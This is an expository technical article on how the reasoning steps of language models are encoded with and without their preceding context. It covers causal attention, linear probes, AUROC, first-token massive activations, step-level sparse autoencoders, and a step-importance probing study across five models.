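# Representing a language model's reasoning steps with and without their context

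## Reasoning steps, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate work before they give an answer. The text between the prompt and the final answer is called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought. Chains can be long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected twenty chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard mathematics questions.

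Sentences in a reasoning chain serve different purposes. One sets up an equation, and another only repeats an earlier result. To study these differences across thousands of sentences, researchers first turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. They can compute the vector from the sentence's text alone, or take it from inside the model as it processes the sentence together with everything before it. A property that is easy to find in one of these vectors may be hard to find in the other.

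### A chain of four steps

Take a small problem: three notebooks and a 5-dollar pen cost 20 dollars together, so how much do two notebooks cost? A model might write:

1. Let x be the price of one notebook.
2. Then 3x + 5 = 20, which means 3x = 15.
3. So x = 5.
4. Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10 dollars.

It then gives its final answer, 10.

A step is one unit of the reasoning chain, usually a sentence, and in practice a mechanical rule splits the chain into steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) ends a step at a blank line, or at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or a new line. Anyone can apply this rule, though it yields some odd fragments, such as "So include." Bogdan and colleagues defend the sentence as a compromise because it is more coherent than a single word and less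 likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning moves. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides chains into stretches that each perform one operation, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic.

The context of a step is the prompt and all the reasoning before that step. For step 3, the context is the notebook problem plus steps 1 and 2. It does not include step 4 or the final answer.

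### From text to activations

Before a model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. "So x = 5." might come to five tokens: "So", "x", "=", "5" and the full stop, though the exact cut varies between models. Each token receives a starting vector from a lookup table. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the model that Bogdan and colleagues used. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer as a sum:

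vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + MLP update

These vectors, one for each token at each layer, are the activations. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens through attention. For the token at position t, an attention unit computes a weight for each position j, multiplies a vector derived from token j by that weight, and adds up the results.

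The models discussed here use causal attention, which means that token t can attend only to tokens 1 to t (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The model enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Attention is causal because the model generates text from left to right, so later tokens do not exist yet when it computes token t.

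The activations at step 3 can depend on the prompt and on steps 1 and 2, but not on step 4. A token's starting vector depends only on that token. In the first layer, attention at position t combines vectors from positions 1 to t, so the result depends only on tokens 1 to t. If every vector after some layer depends only on tokens up to its own position, the same is true after the next layer, because attention there also combines only vectors from positions 1 to t. This therefore holds for every layer. Every token of step 4 comes after every token of step 3, so step 4 cannot affect the activations at step 3.

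An analyst can therefore run all four steps of the finished chain through the model at once and still obtain step-3 activations that step 4 has not affected. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) works through the matrix algebra and finds that a new token adds a row to the attention computation but leaves the results for earlier tokens unchanged. Engineers rely on this when they store the intermediate results for old tokens instead of recomputing them. Nikankin and colleagues rely on it to infer that if a step's activations contain a sign that the step will matter, the sign was there before the model wrote the later steps that use that step.

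Step-3 activations may carry information about step 4, because at the full stop of step 3 the model is already predicting how the next sentence begins. But if a different step 4 was equally likely, the activations cannot reflect which one the model went on to write. Causal attention allows step 3 to depend on its context but does not ensure that it does. The attention weight on an earlier sentence may be close to zero, in which case that sentence has almost no direct effect on the step-3 activations.

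The activations of one step form a block of numbers whose dimensions are the number of tokens, the number of layers and the hidden size, which is the length of each vector. The step "So x = 5." has 5 tokens, so a model with 48 layers and a hidden size of, say, 5,000 produces 1.2 million numbers for it. Analysts reduce this block, usually by averaging over the tokens or by keeping only some of them.

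### Probes

Activations contain too many numbers to read by eye, so researchers usually study them with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest form, which Barez and colleagues call a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a prediction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio (2016), who used it to study what information a network's internal states contain. Developers now also use probes as safety monitors, for instance to flag deceptive intent.

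Suppose the property is whether a step is important, and someone has already labelled many steps as important or removable. The analyst runs each chain through the model, stores one vector per step with its label, and puts most of these pairs into a training set. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the probe's errors on the training steps. The analyst then scores the probe on the held-out steps, which were not used in training. Nikankin and colleagues train on 80 per cent of their labelled steps, evaluate on the rest, and repeat this with three random splits.

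The held-out steps matter because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training set. Any preparation of the data must also keep training and test steps separate. Jeong and colleagues, who compress their vectors before probing them, fit the compression on the training steps and apply it unchanged to the test steps. A stricter design holds out whole problems, so that no chain has steps in both sets. If step 2 of the notebook chain is in the training set and step 3 is in the test set, the two share most of their context, and a probe could score higher by detecting the notebooks.

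Barez and colleagues note that a probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. An earlier review, Yonatan Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), lists the method's limits and discusses causal experiments as a source of evidence about which properties a model uses.

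### Reading accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out steps that the probe labels correctly. It means little without the chance level, the score that a classifier with no relevant information would get. When the two classes are balanced, with as many important steps as removable ones, guessing gives 50 per cent. When they are not, a classifier can score higher by always choosing the larger class. In one setting of Nikankin and colleagues (a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on the MATH-500 problems), about 38 per cent of the steps under study counted as removable and 17 per cent as important, and the rest had no label. A classifier that called every labelled step removable would be right roughly two times in three. Nikankin and colleagues balance their classes partly for this reason. When they assigned the labels at random, their probes' accuracy fell to 50 per cent,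 as expected.

The score from pure guessing also varies. It is typically within about 5 percentage points of 50 per cent on 100 balanced test steps, and within about 1.3 points on 1,500. A score of 54 per cent on 100 steps is therefore not evidence that a probe does better than guessing.

Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, because most probes output a score and someone has to choose how high it must be for a step to count as important. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (*LxCIM*, 2025). Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

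A small example shows how AUROC differs from accuracy. Suppose a probe gives three important steps the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three removable steps the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The important step scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an important and a removable step (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe labels four of the six steps correctly, an accuracy of 67 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises the accuracy to 83 per cent, although the probe has not changed. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore does not mean that the probe is right 89 per cent of the time, and subtracting an accuracy from an AUROC does not give a meaningful number.

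Jeong and colleagues measured how well classifiers can identify which of eight operations a stretch of reasoning performs, using chains from the model Qwen3-8B. A classifier that knew only the position of the stretch in the chain reached an AUROC of 0.718. One that saw only its words reached 0.849, and a probe on activations reached 0.937. The probe therefore scored 0.437 above chance (0.5), but only 0.088 above the classifier that saw the words. The second difference is the informative one for judging what activations offer beyond the text.

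Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC is misleading when one class is rare, as when one operation is compared with seven others. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that it can be, because a large number of false alarms is still a small fraction of a very large class. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that AUROC correctly measures how well the scores separate two groups, whatever their sizes. The dispute hardly matters when the classes are balanced. The 2024 work also says that no AUROC value in itself makes a model "useful".

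### The same sentence in two chains

In a second problem, the model has to find the area of a rectangle that is 12 centimetres long and has a diagonal of 13 centimetres. In its chain, the model writes x for the width. It uses the fact that 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a right triangle to reach the step "So x = 5." Then it multiplies 12 by 5.

The sentence is identical to step 3 of the notebook chain, character for character, but its activations differ. In the notebook chain, the attention updates draw on notebooks and on 3x = 15, while here they draw on a rectangle whose width the previous sentence has already stated. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) makes the general point that encoding a piece of text independently omits its dependencies on whatever came before. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *KV Packet* that answers degrade badly when a system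 computes internal vectors for several documents separately and then concatenates them as if the model had processed the documents in sequence. They suspect that much of the damage comes from the abrupt joins between documents and not from missing content. This is a useful warning that two vectors for one sentence can differ for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

Some of the difference does reflect the reasoning. Jeong and colleagues studied common tokens that appear in more than one kind of operation. In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, occurrences of the same token from different operations were mixed together. By the middle layers they had separated by operation, and in the final layer they mixed again somewhat. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that "therefore" has dissimilar deep-layer vectors in two different chains because each vector encodes a different intermediate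 result.

A sentence's importance can depend on its place in the chain. In the notebook chain, step 3 performs the division that yields the price. In the rectangle chain, the same sentence repeats what the previous sentence established and could be removed without loss. A reasonable labeller might call the first important and the second removable. A classifier that receives only the text has to give both the same label, so it would get one of them wrong, however powerful it is and however much data it trains on. If the sentence occurred a hundred times in a dataset, sixty times as an important step and forty times as a removable one, no text-only classifier could label more than sixty of them correctly.

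That ceiling is strict only for exact repeats, and long sentences rarely repeat exactly. A step's wording may also show much of what makes it important. For example, "So remainder 3.", which Nikankin and colleagues' procedure labels important, contains a result, while the removable "So include." does not. How much the context adds therefore has to be measured, and Nikankin and colleagues find that probes for step importance lose much of their accuracy without it.

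The choice to include or leave out context matters for interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, because people want to use reasoning chains as evidence of whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, and on which part of it. Whether a step repeats, corrects or completes something earlier depends on both the step and its context, and a vector computed from the step alone leaves out the context. If an analyst finds no sign of importance in such vectors, the result may reflect how the vectors were computed rather than how the model works.

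## How a step is encoded alone, in place, or in between

To get a vector for a step, an analyst splits the chain into steps, chooses the text to give the model, runs the model, and reduces the activations at the step's tokens to a single list of numbers. Full-context and context-free representations are meant to differ only in the text given to the model. Removing the context also disturbs the way many models process a step's first token, an effect unrelated to the reasoning.

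### Where a step begins and ends

The splitting rule determines how much text is encoded when a step is encoded alone. Step 2 of the notebook chain is "Then 3x + 5 = 20, which means 3x = 15." If the rule splits by sentence, both equations are in the same step, so a context-free vector can reflect that the second follows from the first. If the rule also split at commas, a context-free vector for "which means 3x = 15" would not reflect the first equation. Longer steps therefore tend to reduce the difference between vectors made with and without context, and a result for sentences may not hold for paragraphs.

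Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, cut only at line breaks, so every step ends with the same token. Jeong and colleagues, whose units are operations, used GPT-5 to label the stretches. They dropped stretches longer than 300 tokens, and shortened any others longer than 50 tokens to a 50-token window around the point where the model was least certain what to write. Human annotators reached a majority label for 81 of 84 sampled stretches, and GPT-5 chose the same label for 64 of them. The annotators mainly checked the labels, so the accuracy of the boundaries is largely unknown.

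### Running the model and pooling

Write x for the prompt (unrelated to the x in the notebook problem), s₁ to sᵢ for the steps so far, and h(text) for the activations that the model computes for a text, at every token and every layer. The two vectors for step i are:

r_free = pool(h(sᵢ))

r_full = pool(h(x, s₁, …, sᵢ) at the tokens of sᵢ)

"Pool" is any operation that reduces a block of activations to one vector. Both lines use the same model and weights. For r_full, the analyst runs the model over everything through step i, then keeps only the activations of step i. The context can therefore affect r_full only through information that attention has moved into that step's tokens.

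Nikankin and colleagues pool by averaging over the step's tokens separately at each layer, then joining the layer averages end to end. For "So x = 5." in the earlier 48-layer example, this reduces 1.2 million numbers to 48 × 5,000 = 240,000. Their probe passes this vector through 128 intermediate units, so it would have about 31 million weights. They also tried averaging over the layers as well, which would leave only 5,000 numbers here. In another test, they gave the unpooled block to a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, but it took much more compute to train and did worse.

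For r_full, Nikankin and colleagues first delete sentences from the chain that state the answer or are enough on their own to produce it. They then give the model the problem and the remaining chain, up to the point where the model can already answer correctly. The activations therefore come from a second pass over an edited chain and may differ somewhat from those the model computed while writing the original.

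Averaging a step's token vectors ignores the order of the tokens and gives "So" as much weight as "5". The alternative is to keep the vector of one token, and the choice of token matters. Under causal attention, the first token of a step has access to the entire preceding context but not to the rest of the step, so its full-context vector mostly reflects the model's prediction of what comes next. Without the context, the first token's vector depends on that token alone, so all steps that begin with "So" would have the same vector. The last token has access to the whole step with or without the context.

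Zhang and colleagues represent each step by the vector of the newline token that ends it, taken from a single layer after running the question and the whole response through the model. Every newline starts with the same embedding, so any later difference between newline vectors must come through attention, either from the step or from the context. It is not possible to tell which from the vector alone.

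Jeong and colleagues mainly use the middle token of each stretch but also report results for averages. On chains from Qwen3-8B that ended in a wrong answer, their probes identified the operation in error-free stretches with an AUROC of 0.971 from averaged vectors and 0.937 from middle tokens. They found that the signal is concentrated in a few cue words in the early layers and spreads across the stretch by the middle layers. A single-token vector is therefore more likely to miss the signal in the early layers.

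### Encoders that see only text

A text-only baseline encodes each step from its text, without the studied model. The simplest one Nikankin and colleagues use is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives each step one number per word or phrase. The number grows with how often the phrase occurs in the step and shrinks with how many steps contain it, so "remainder 3" gets more weight than "so". They use phrases of one to five words and keep up to 100,000 of them. TF-IDF doesn't represent meaning, so it treats "half of" and "divided by two" as unrelated.

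A sentence transformer is a network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Nikankin and colleagues use a small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, without further training. They train their third encoder, ModernBERT, further to predict importance, once with context and once without. The classifier on top has the same design as the activation probe.

r_full and TF-IDF differ in both encoder and context, so a drop in accuracy between them can't be attributed to either one alone. r_full and r_free use the same encoder, as do the two versions of ModernBERT, except that those were trained separately.

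ModernBERT is also bidirectional, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. If it receives the whole notebook chain, its vector for "So x = 5." can reflect that the next step multiplies 2 by 5. This comes close to revealing the label, since a step matters largely because later steps use it. A fair comparison with a causal model would require cutting the text at the end of the step.

The same problem affects Gemini-2.5-Pro, the language model that Nikankin and colleagues use as a judge. In the full-context condition, they give it the question and the entire chain, with the target step marked, and tell it to check whether any later sentence uses that step. The judge therefore has information that r_full cannot contain. But it receives no labelled examples, while the classifiers train on many. The judge's accuracy is low (60 per cent at most), perhaps partly because it applies a different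 standard for what counts as removable.

### What else changes when a step runs alone

Some steps lose meaning without the earlier text. In two steps from chains that Nikankin and colleagues labelled, "Then compute their average." and "r² must be one of these.", the words "their" and "these" no longer refer to anything. In "So x = 5.", x could be a price or a width. The comparison with r_full is meant to detect this loss.

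Encoding a step alone also has side effects. Many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a text than after a space, so the step's first token may change. Position numbers also restart. In GPT-2 this changes the input, because the model adds a learned vector for each position. Llama and many later models use rotary position embeddings, which make attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Distances within a step stay the same when the step moves, so in these models the restart makes no difference by itself. However, the step's first token is now the first token of the whole input, which does make a difference.

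In most language models, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that it attracts a large share of attention whatever its meaning. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), this happens even when the first token is not a special start token. The first token usually also has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries (channels) of its vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them on the first token, on punctuation and line breaks, and on some words with little meaning, such as "of". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual criterion as a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median.

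In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested how each model responded to the items of its vocabulary in first position. Massive activations developed for 98.4 per cent of the items in two Qwen2.5 models and 99.9 per cent in two Qwen3 models, but rarely when the same items appeared later. The three DeepSeek models that Nikankin and colleagues study derive from the Qwen2.5 family, so the effect probably occurs in them too.

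Sun and colleagues explain it by the first token's isolation. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed linear transformation to it in every text. Over a few layers this turns its vector towards a particular direction. An early MLP then amplifies whatever points that way:

output in an affected channel ≈ λ × (component of the token's vector along that direction)²

The factor λ is very large, and for most other tokens the component is close to zero. Each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so the resulting values persist until a late layer subtracts them. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, they appear around the fourth layer and disappear around the twenty-seventh. A recipe that keeps all layers therefore includes them in most of its vector.

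How the large values arise is still disputed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and that a single channel in the input to the MLP controls whether the large values appear. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer is enough to separate first tokens from all others. The consequences for pooling are the same under each account.

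When a step is in place, the large values are on the first token of the prompt, which the step's average leaves out, but when the step runs alone, they are on its first token. If a five-token step has a value of 5,000 in one channel of its first token and values near 1 in that channel for its other tokens, the channel's average is about 1,000. If the remaining 5,000 or so channels have averages of about 1 in magnitude, two unrelated five-token steps will have a cosine similarity of about 0.995, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. A ten-token step would average about 500 in the same channel, so the average there depends mostly on the step's length.

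The other channels keep their information, and a probe could in principle learn to ignore the large one, depending on training and how the analyst scales the vectors. Jeong and colleagues, who work with steps in place, scale every vector to length 1 before probing. Doing the same to the isolated step in this example would make the informative channels about 14 times smaller than if the large value were absent.

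The few huge entries in the first token's vector also affect the rest of the step. Before each attention update, the model normalises every vector to a standard size, which pushes the other entries in that vector towards zero. Later tokens that attend to the first token therefore get nearly the same information whatever that token is. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that, after one particular layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. For example, Nikankin and colleagues label the step "not perfect square." as important. Its most important word is "not", but if the step runs alone, the later tokens can get little information about that word in the middle layers. They may have picked it up in the first few layers, before the large values appear.

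Encoding a step alone can also affect its last token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* lists LLaMA2-7B among models in which the first full stop or line break also develops massive activations. In an isolated step, this is the step's own full stop, whereas in a complete chain it is usually somewhere in the prompt or the opening steps.

### What a start token changes

Many models have a start token, a marker placed before every text. An analyst can put it in front of an isolated step and leave it out of the average. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Mistral-7B, the first full stop normally has the massive activations, but a start token in first position has them instead. According to the same paper, massive activations in Llama-2 depend on a token's position rather than its identity, so the start token should help there just by being first.

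Gemma models behave differently. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models only when the input included the start token. Leaving the token out also made every Gemma model they tested worse at predicting text. Encoding an isolated step without it therefore avoids the large values in these models, but it also puts them in conditions they handle badly.

Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, but the newer Olmo 3 model that Nikankin and colleagues use may still have them. Whether a model has them seems to depend partly on the design of its normalisation. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest activation reached 3,818 in the standard design and 92 in a variant that normalises differently around attention, while their measure of how common attention sinks are fell only from 46 to 42 per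 cent. A model can therefore have a sink at the step's first word without the very large values that distort an average.

Nikankin and colleagues describe their context-free input as the target step without any preceding reasoning, which leaves open whether a start token came first. Running the isolated steps with and without a start token would take little compute and would help show how much of an accuracy gap is due to the first token.

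### Between full context and none

A partial-context representation keeps some of the context, or replaces it with something else. The table lists five kinds.

| Representation | What precedes the step in the input | What its difference from r_full reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The prompt | The earlier reasoning |
| Last k steps | The k steps before it | The prompt and more distant steps |
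| Masked attention | Everything, with part of it hidden | The hidden part |
| Average over unrelated contexts | Steps from other chains, several times over | The content of this particular chain |
| Neutral prefix | A fixed phrase | The whole of the real context |

With the prompt only, the model reads the notebook problem and then immediately "So x = 5," without the derivation. It can still connect the 5 with the price of something. The model would not normally write such a jump, so some of the difference from r_full may come from the jump itself, as Chen and colleagues suspected for documents joined end to end.

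Varying the window of k preceding steps shows how far back the useful information lies. For "So x = 5.", the previous step alone (k = 1) shows whether the step is the notebook chain's division or the rectangle chain's repetition, even if it doesn't mention the problem's subject. If accuracy reaches the full-context level at a small k, the probe mostly needs local information. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the model must have drawn on distant text, or the prompt matters.

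Masking works differently because the model still processes the entire text. Jeong and colleagues block the first token of a stretch from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and find that this token's vector then matches the operation of its stretch less well. The token's position is unchanged, and the prompt's first token can still act as the attention sink. No indirect route remains either, because causal attention only carries information forwards, so tokens before those 30 cannot have absorbed anything from them. Masking an older part of the chain would leave an indirect route. If the analyst hides step 1 only from step 3, step 2 can still pass on information from step 1, so the analyst has to hide step 1 from step 2 as well.

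In a model with rotary positions, hiding the whole context from a step's tokens gives the same result as running the step alone, including the massive activations on its first word. Hiding all of the context except the start token is more useful, because the step's tokens can't attend to the earlier reasoning but the attention sink stays on the start token.

Nikankin and colleagues compute an average over unrelated contexts, though they use it as a replacement for a step's activations in an intervention and not as input to a probe. They append the step to ten randomly sampled chains, each time after a randomly chosen step, and average the ten sets of activations:

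r_avg = (1/10) × sum over j = 1, …, 10 of pool(h(cⱼ, sᵢ) at the tokens of sᵢ)

where cⱼ is the text taken from the j-th chain. The average keeps what the step contributes regardless of context. If the effects of the ten contexts are independent, their variance falls to a tenth, so some noise remains. The step is never first in the input, so its first word is not the sink. Its variables may acquire wrong referents instead of none, however, since the x in a borrowed chain might be an angle.

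Researchers had studied the same problem with single words. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) reports that words fed to a model on their own produced vectors that did "dismally" on standard tests. The models had not been trained on isolated words, and averaging a word's vectors over many sentences worked better. But an average still discards a lot of information. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that one fixed vector per word explains less than 5 per cent of the variance in that word's vectors across contexts in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. A fixed vector should explain more of the variance for a whole step, which has more content of its own than a single word, but the word result doesn't show how much more.

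A neutral prefix takes less compute because it needs only one run. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) puts a short phrase before each word, as in "meaning: dog", and reports benefits similar to averaging over many contexts. For a reasoning step, the prefix could be something like "One line of a solution:". The prefix occupies the first position in place of the step, and because it is the same for every step, it gives the probe no information about any particular chain.

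### An autoencoder that subtracts the context

The variants so far limit what the model reads. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead let the encoder read the full context, then try to keep that context out of the resulting vector (*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*).

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an input into a vector, called the code, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, training also pushes most entries of the code to zero, and researchers hope that each remaining entry stands for something recognisable. Researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders to the activations of single tokens, and Zhang and colleagues apply them to their newline vectors. Yang and colleagues' design instead takes the text of a whole step as input and reconstructs that text.

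The encoder is a small language model that reads the context C, a separator and the step s. Its final vector h passes through one more layer to give the code:

ĥ = ReLU(W·h + b)

W and b are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder receives the context again, together with the code, and generates the step token by token. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = −(1/T) × sum over t of log P(token t | C, ĥ, earlier tokens of s) + λ × ‖ĥ‖₁

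The first term is low when the decoder assigns high probability to the step's T tokens. The second sums the absolute values of the code's entries, so every non-zero entry increases it. Yang and colleagues adjust λ during training. When the average of ‖ĥ‖₁ over a window is above a target of 10, they raise λ by 1 per cent, and when the average is below the target, they lower λ by 1 per cent. They add a little random noise to the code so that tiny numerical differences cannot carry information.

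This favors codes that omit whatever the context already supplies. For "So x = 5." in the notebook chain, the decoder has 3x = 15 in its context and could derive the 5 from it, so the code need only convey that the next move is to solve for x. Copying the equation into the code would raise the second term without improving the first. If the step contained a mistake, such as "So x = 6.", the code would have to include the 6, because the context makes it unlikely.

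The penalty discourages context in the code but does not rule it out, so Yang and colleagues test for leaks. They encode a step in its own context, decode it in a different one, and have three language models rate whether the output repeats material from the original context. The average ratings range from 4.91 to 4.99 on a scale where 5 means fully independent. This is good evidence that the decoder does not reproduce the original context as text, but the code might still contain traces of it that a probe could find and this test would miss.

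Yang and colleagues then train probes on the codes. They compare the codes with the dense vectors h and with two versions of an ordinary token-level sparse autoencoder, one that uses a step's last token and one that combines all its tokens. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and from MATH-500. "Logicality" means whether a step connects sensibly to what precedes it, regardless of whether the step is correct.

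| Input to the probe | Correctness, GSM8K (%) | Correctness, MATH-500 (%) | Logicality, MATH-500 (%) | Length error, GSM8K / MATH-500 | First-token perplexity, GSM8K / MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical baseline | 70.5 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 28.0 / 33.3 | 61.0 / 75.0 |
| Token-level code, last token | 72.4 | 86.8 | 60.6 | 29.1 / 31.6 | 103.5 / 49.2 |
| Token-level codes, combined | 74.4 | 86.9 | 67.4 | 25.8 / 30.3 | 61.6 / 18.6 |
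| Step-level code, Qwen | 78.6 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 4.1 / 1.5 |
| Dense vector h, Qwen | 72.3 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 22.7 / 30.4 | 16.8 / 15.9 |
| Step-level code, Llama | 80.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 | 2.0 / 1.6 | 2.7 / 1.6 |
| Dense vector h, Llama | 73.4 | 79.1 | 63.4 | 20.6 / 29.2 | 19.0 / 16.0 |

Lower is better for both length error and perplexity, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the probe predicts the first token with certainty. The step-level codes score much better on both measures, but this is less impressive than it looks because Yang and colleagues derive the labels from the text that the decoder generates from these same codes. To succeed at its training task, a code had to determine the length and first word of that text.

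Correctness and logicality are harder tests. The step-level codes lead on GSM8K correctness and, by 4 to 9 percentage points, on logicality. On MATH-500 correctness, however, the combined token-level codes reach 86.9 per cent, against 82.7 for the Qwen version of the step-level codes and 86.2 for the Llama version. The token-level codes may do better there because they mix the step with its context, and whether a step is correct often depends on facts in the context, but this doesn't explain why they do worse on logicality, which depends on the context at least as much. The MATH-500 labels are also less reliable, since GPT-4o-mini assigned them, whereas the GSM8K labels come from checking the arithmetic with a program.

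The three-layer probes are also more accurate with the sparse codes than with the dense vectors in every column, even though each code is computed from the dense vector and cannot contain anything about the step that the vector lacks. The information is just easier for the probes to extract from the code. Higher accuracy with one representation therefore doesn't prove that it holds more information.

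Yang and colleagues conclude that language models at least partly know, while generating, whether their steps are correct, but the experiment only weakly supports this. The encoder computes a step's vector only after the step is finished. More importantly, the encoder starts as Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, and training on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions then changes its weights. The probes therefore measure what the trained encoder makes available, which the original model may not compute at all. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, train their autoencoder on activations from a model whose weights they don't change. Yang and colleagues also don't test an encoder that reads the step by itself, so they can't estimate how much the context contributes.

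## The step-importance experiment and its accuracy gap

In April 2026, Nikankin and colleagues published a direct comparison of r_full and r_free. They trained probes to separate important steps from removable ones, using five models and two sets of mathematics problems. The probes were right 80 to 84 per cent of the time on full-context representations and 57 to 76 per cent on context-free ones. An automatic procedure labelled the steps by deleting parts of a reasoning chain and checking whether the model could still answer, so the meaning of the accuracy gap depends on how that procedure works.

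### Models, problems and filters

The models are OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI, and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smaller problem set, MATH-500, has 500 competition problems. The larger set, *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), contains problems from United States mathematics contests held between 1950 and 2024, and a program can check the answers to 4,780 of them. HARP's problems have six levels of difficulty, and the three weaker models (the two smaller DeepSeek models and Olmo) received only levels 1 to 4. The two sets are not fully independent, because 781 HARP problems also appear in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes.

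Each model wrote one chain per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Four filters then removed most of the chains. The table shows how many HARP chains remained after each filter and how many MATH-500 chains passed all four.

| Model | HARP problems | Chain finished | Chain needed | Answer correct | Sufficient without shortcuts | MATH-500 chains left |
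|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5,280 | 4,726 | 4,360 | 3,578 | 2,430 | 235 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 4,886 | 2,752 | 2,465 | 2,169 | 726 | 114 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4,886 | 3,825 | 3,219 | 2,808 | 938 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 5,280 | 4,019 | 3,391 | 3,014 | 1,022 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 4,886 | 3,194 | 2,838 | 2,539 | 1,087 | 156 |

The starting figure of 5,280 is exactly 500 more than the number of checkable HARP problems, so the HARP counts may include MATH-500 by mistake.

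The length limit probably removes hard problems more often than easy ones, since Yue and colleagues found that models write longer chains for harder problems. A chain counts as needed if the model, told to answer without reasoning, is wrong in at least four of five attempts. This filter removes easy problems and problems whose answers the model has memorised, as it may well have done with old contest questions on public websites.

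In the last filter, Nikankin and colleagues delete all shortcut steps, which give away the answer, and keep the chain only if the model can still answer from the remaining steps. A step is a shortcut if the model can answer correctly from that step alone, if it contains the boxed final answer, or if it is a sentence such as "So the answer is −21". On HARP, two-thirds of the remaining DeepSeek chains fail the filter, compared with one-third of GPT-OSS's. The failures probably include many chains in which the deleted sentence contained the last part of the reasoning. Between 15 and 47 per cent of the original problems pass all the filters, depending on the model and dataset, and the results below cover only those problems.

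### Sufficiency and attainability

The labelling procedure has to decide, many times per chain, whether a shortened chain is still good enough. It uses two scores. For a set of steps T, kept in their original order:

Sufficiency(T) = (correct answers in 5 attempts) / 5

In each attempt, the model receives the prompt, the steps in T and the beginning of an answer sentence, and must complete the answer without further reasoning. The attempts differ because the model samples its tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

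Sufficiency alone would favour absurd chains. The single sentence "The answer is 10" is perfectly sufficient for the notebook problem, because the model only has to copy the number. The other score therefore measures how natural the shortened chain is as a continuation of the prompt x:

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(full chain | x)] / [PPL(direct answer | x) − PPL(full chain | x)]

PPL stands for perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Attainability is 1 for the full chain and 0 for a direct answer, where the correct answer comes straight after the problem. If the full chain has a perplexity of 1.5 and the direct answer 6.5, then a shortened chain with a perplexity of 2.5 has an attainability of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

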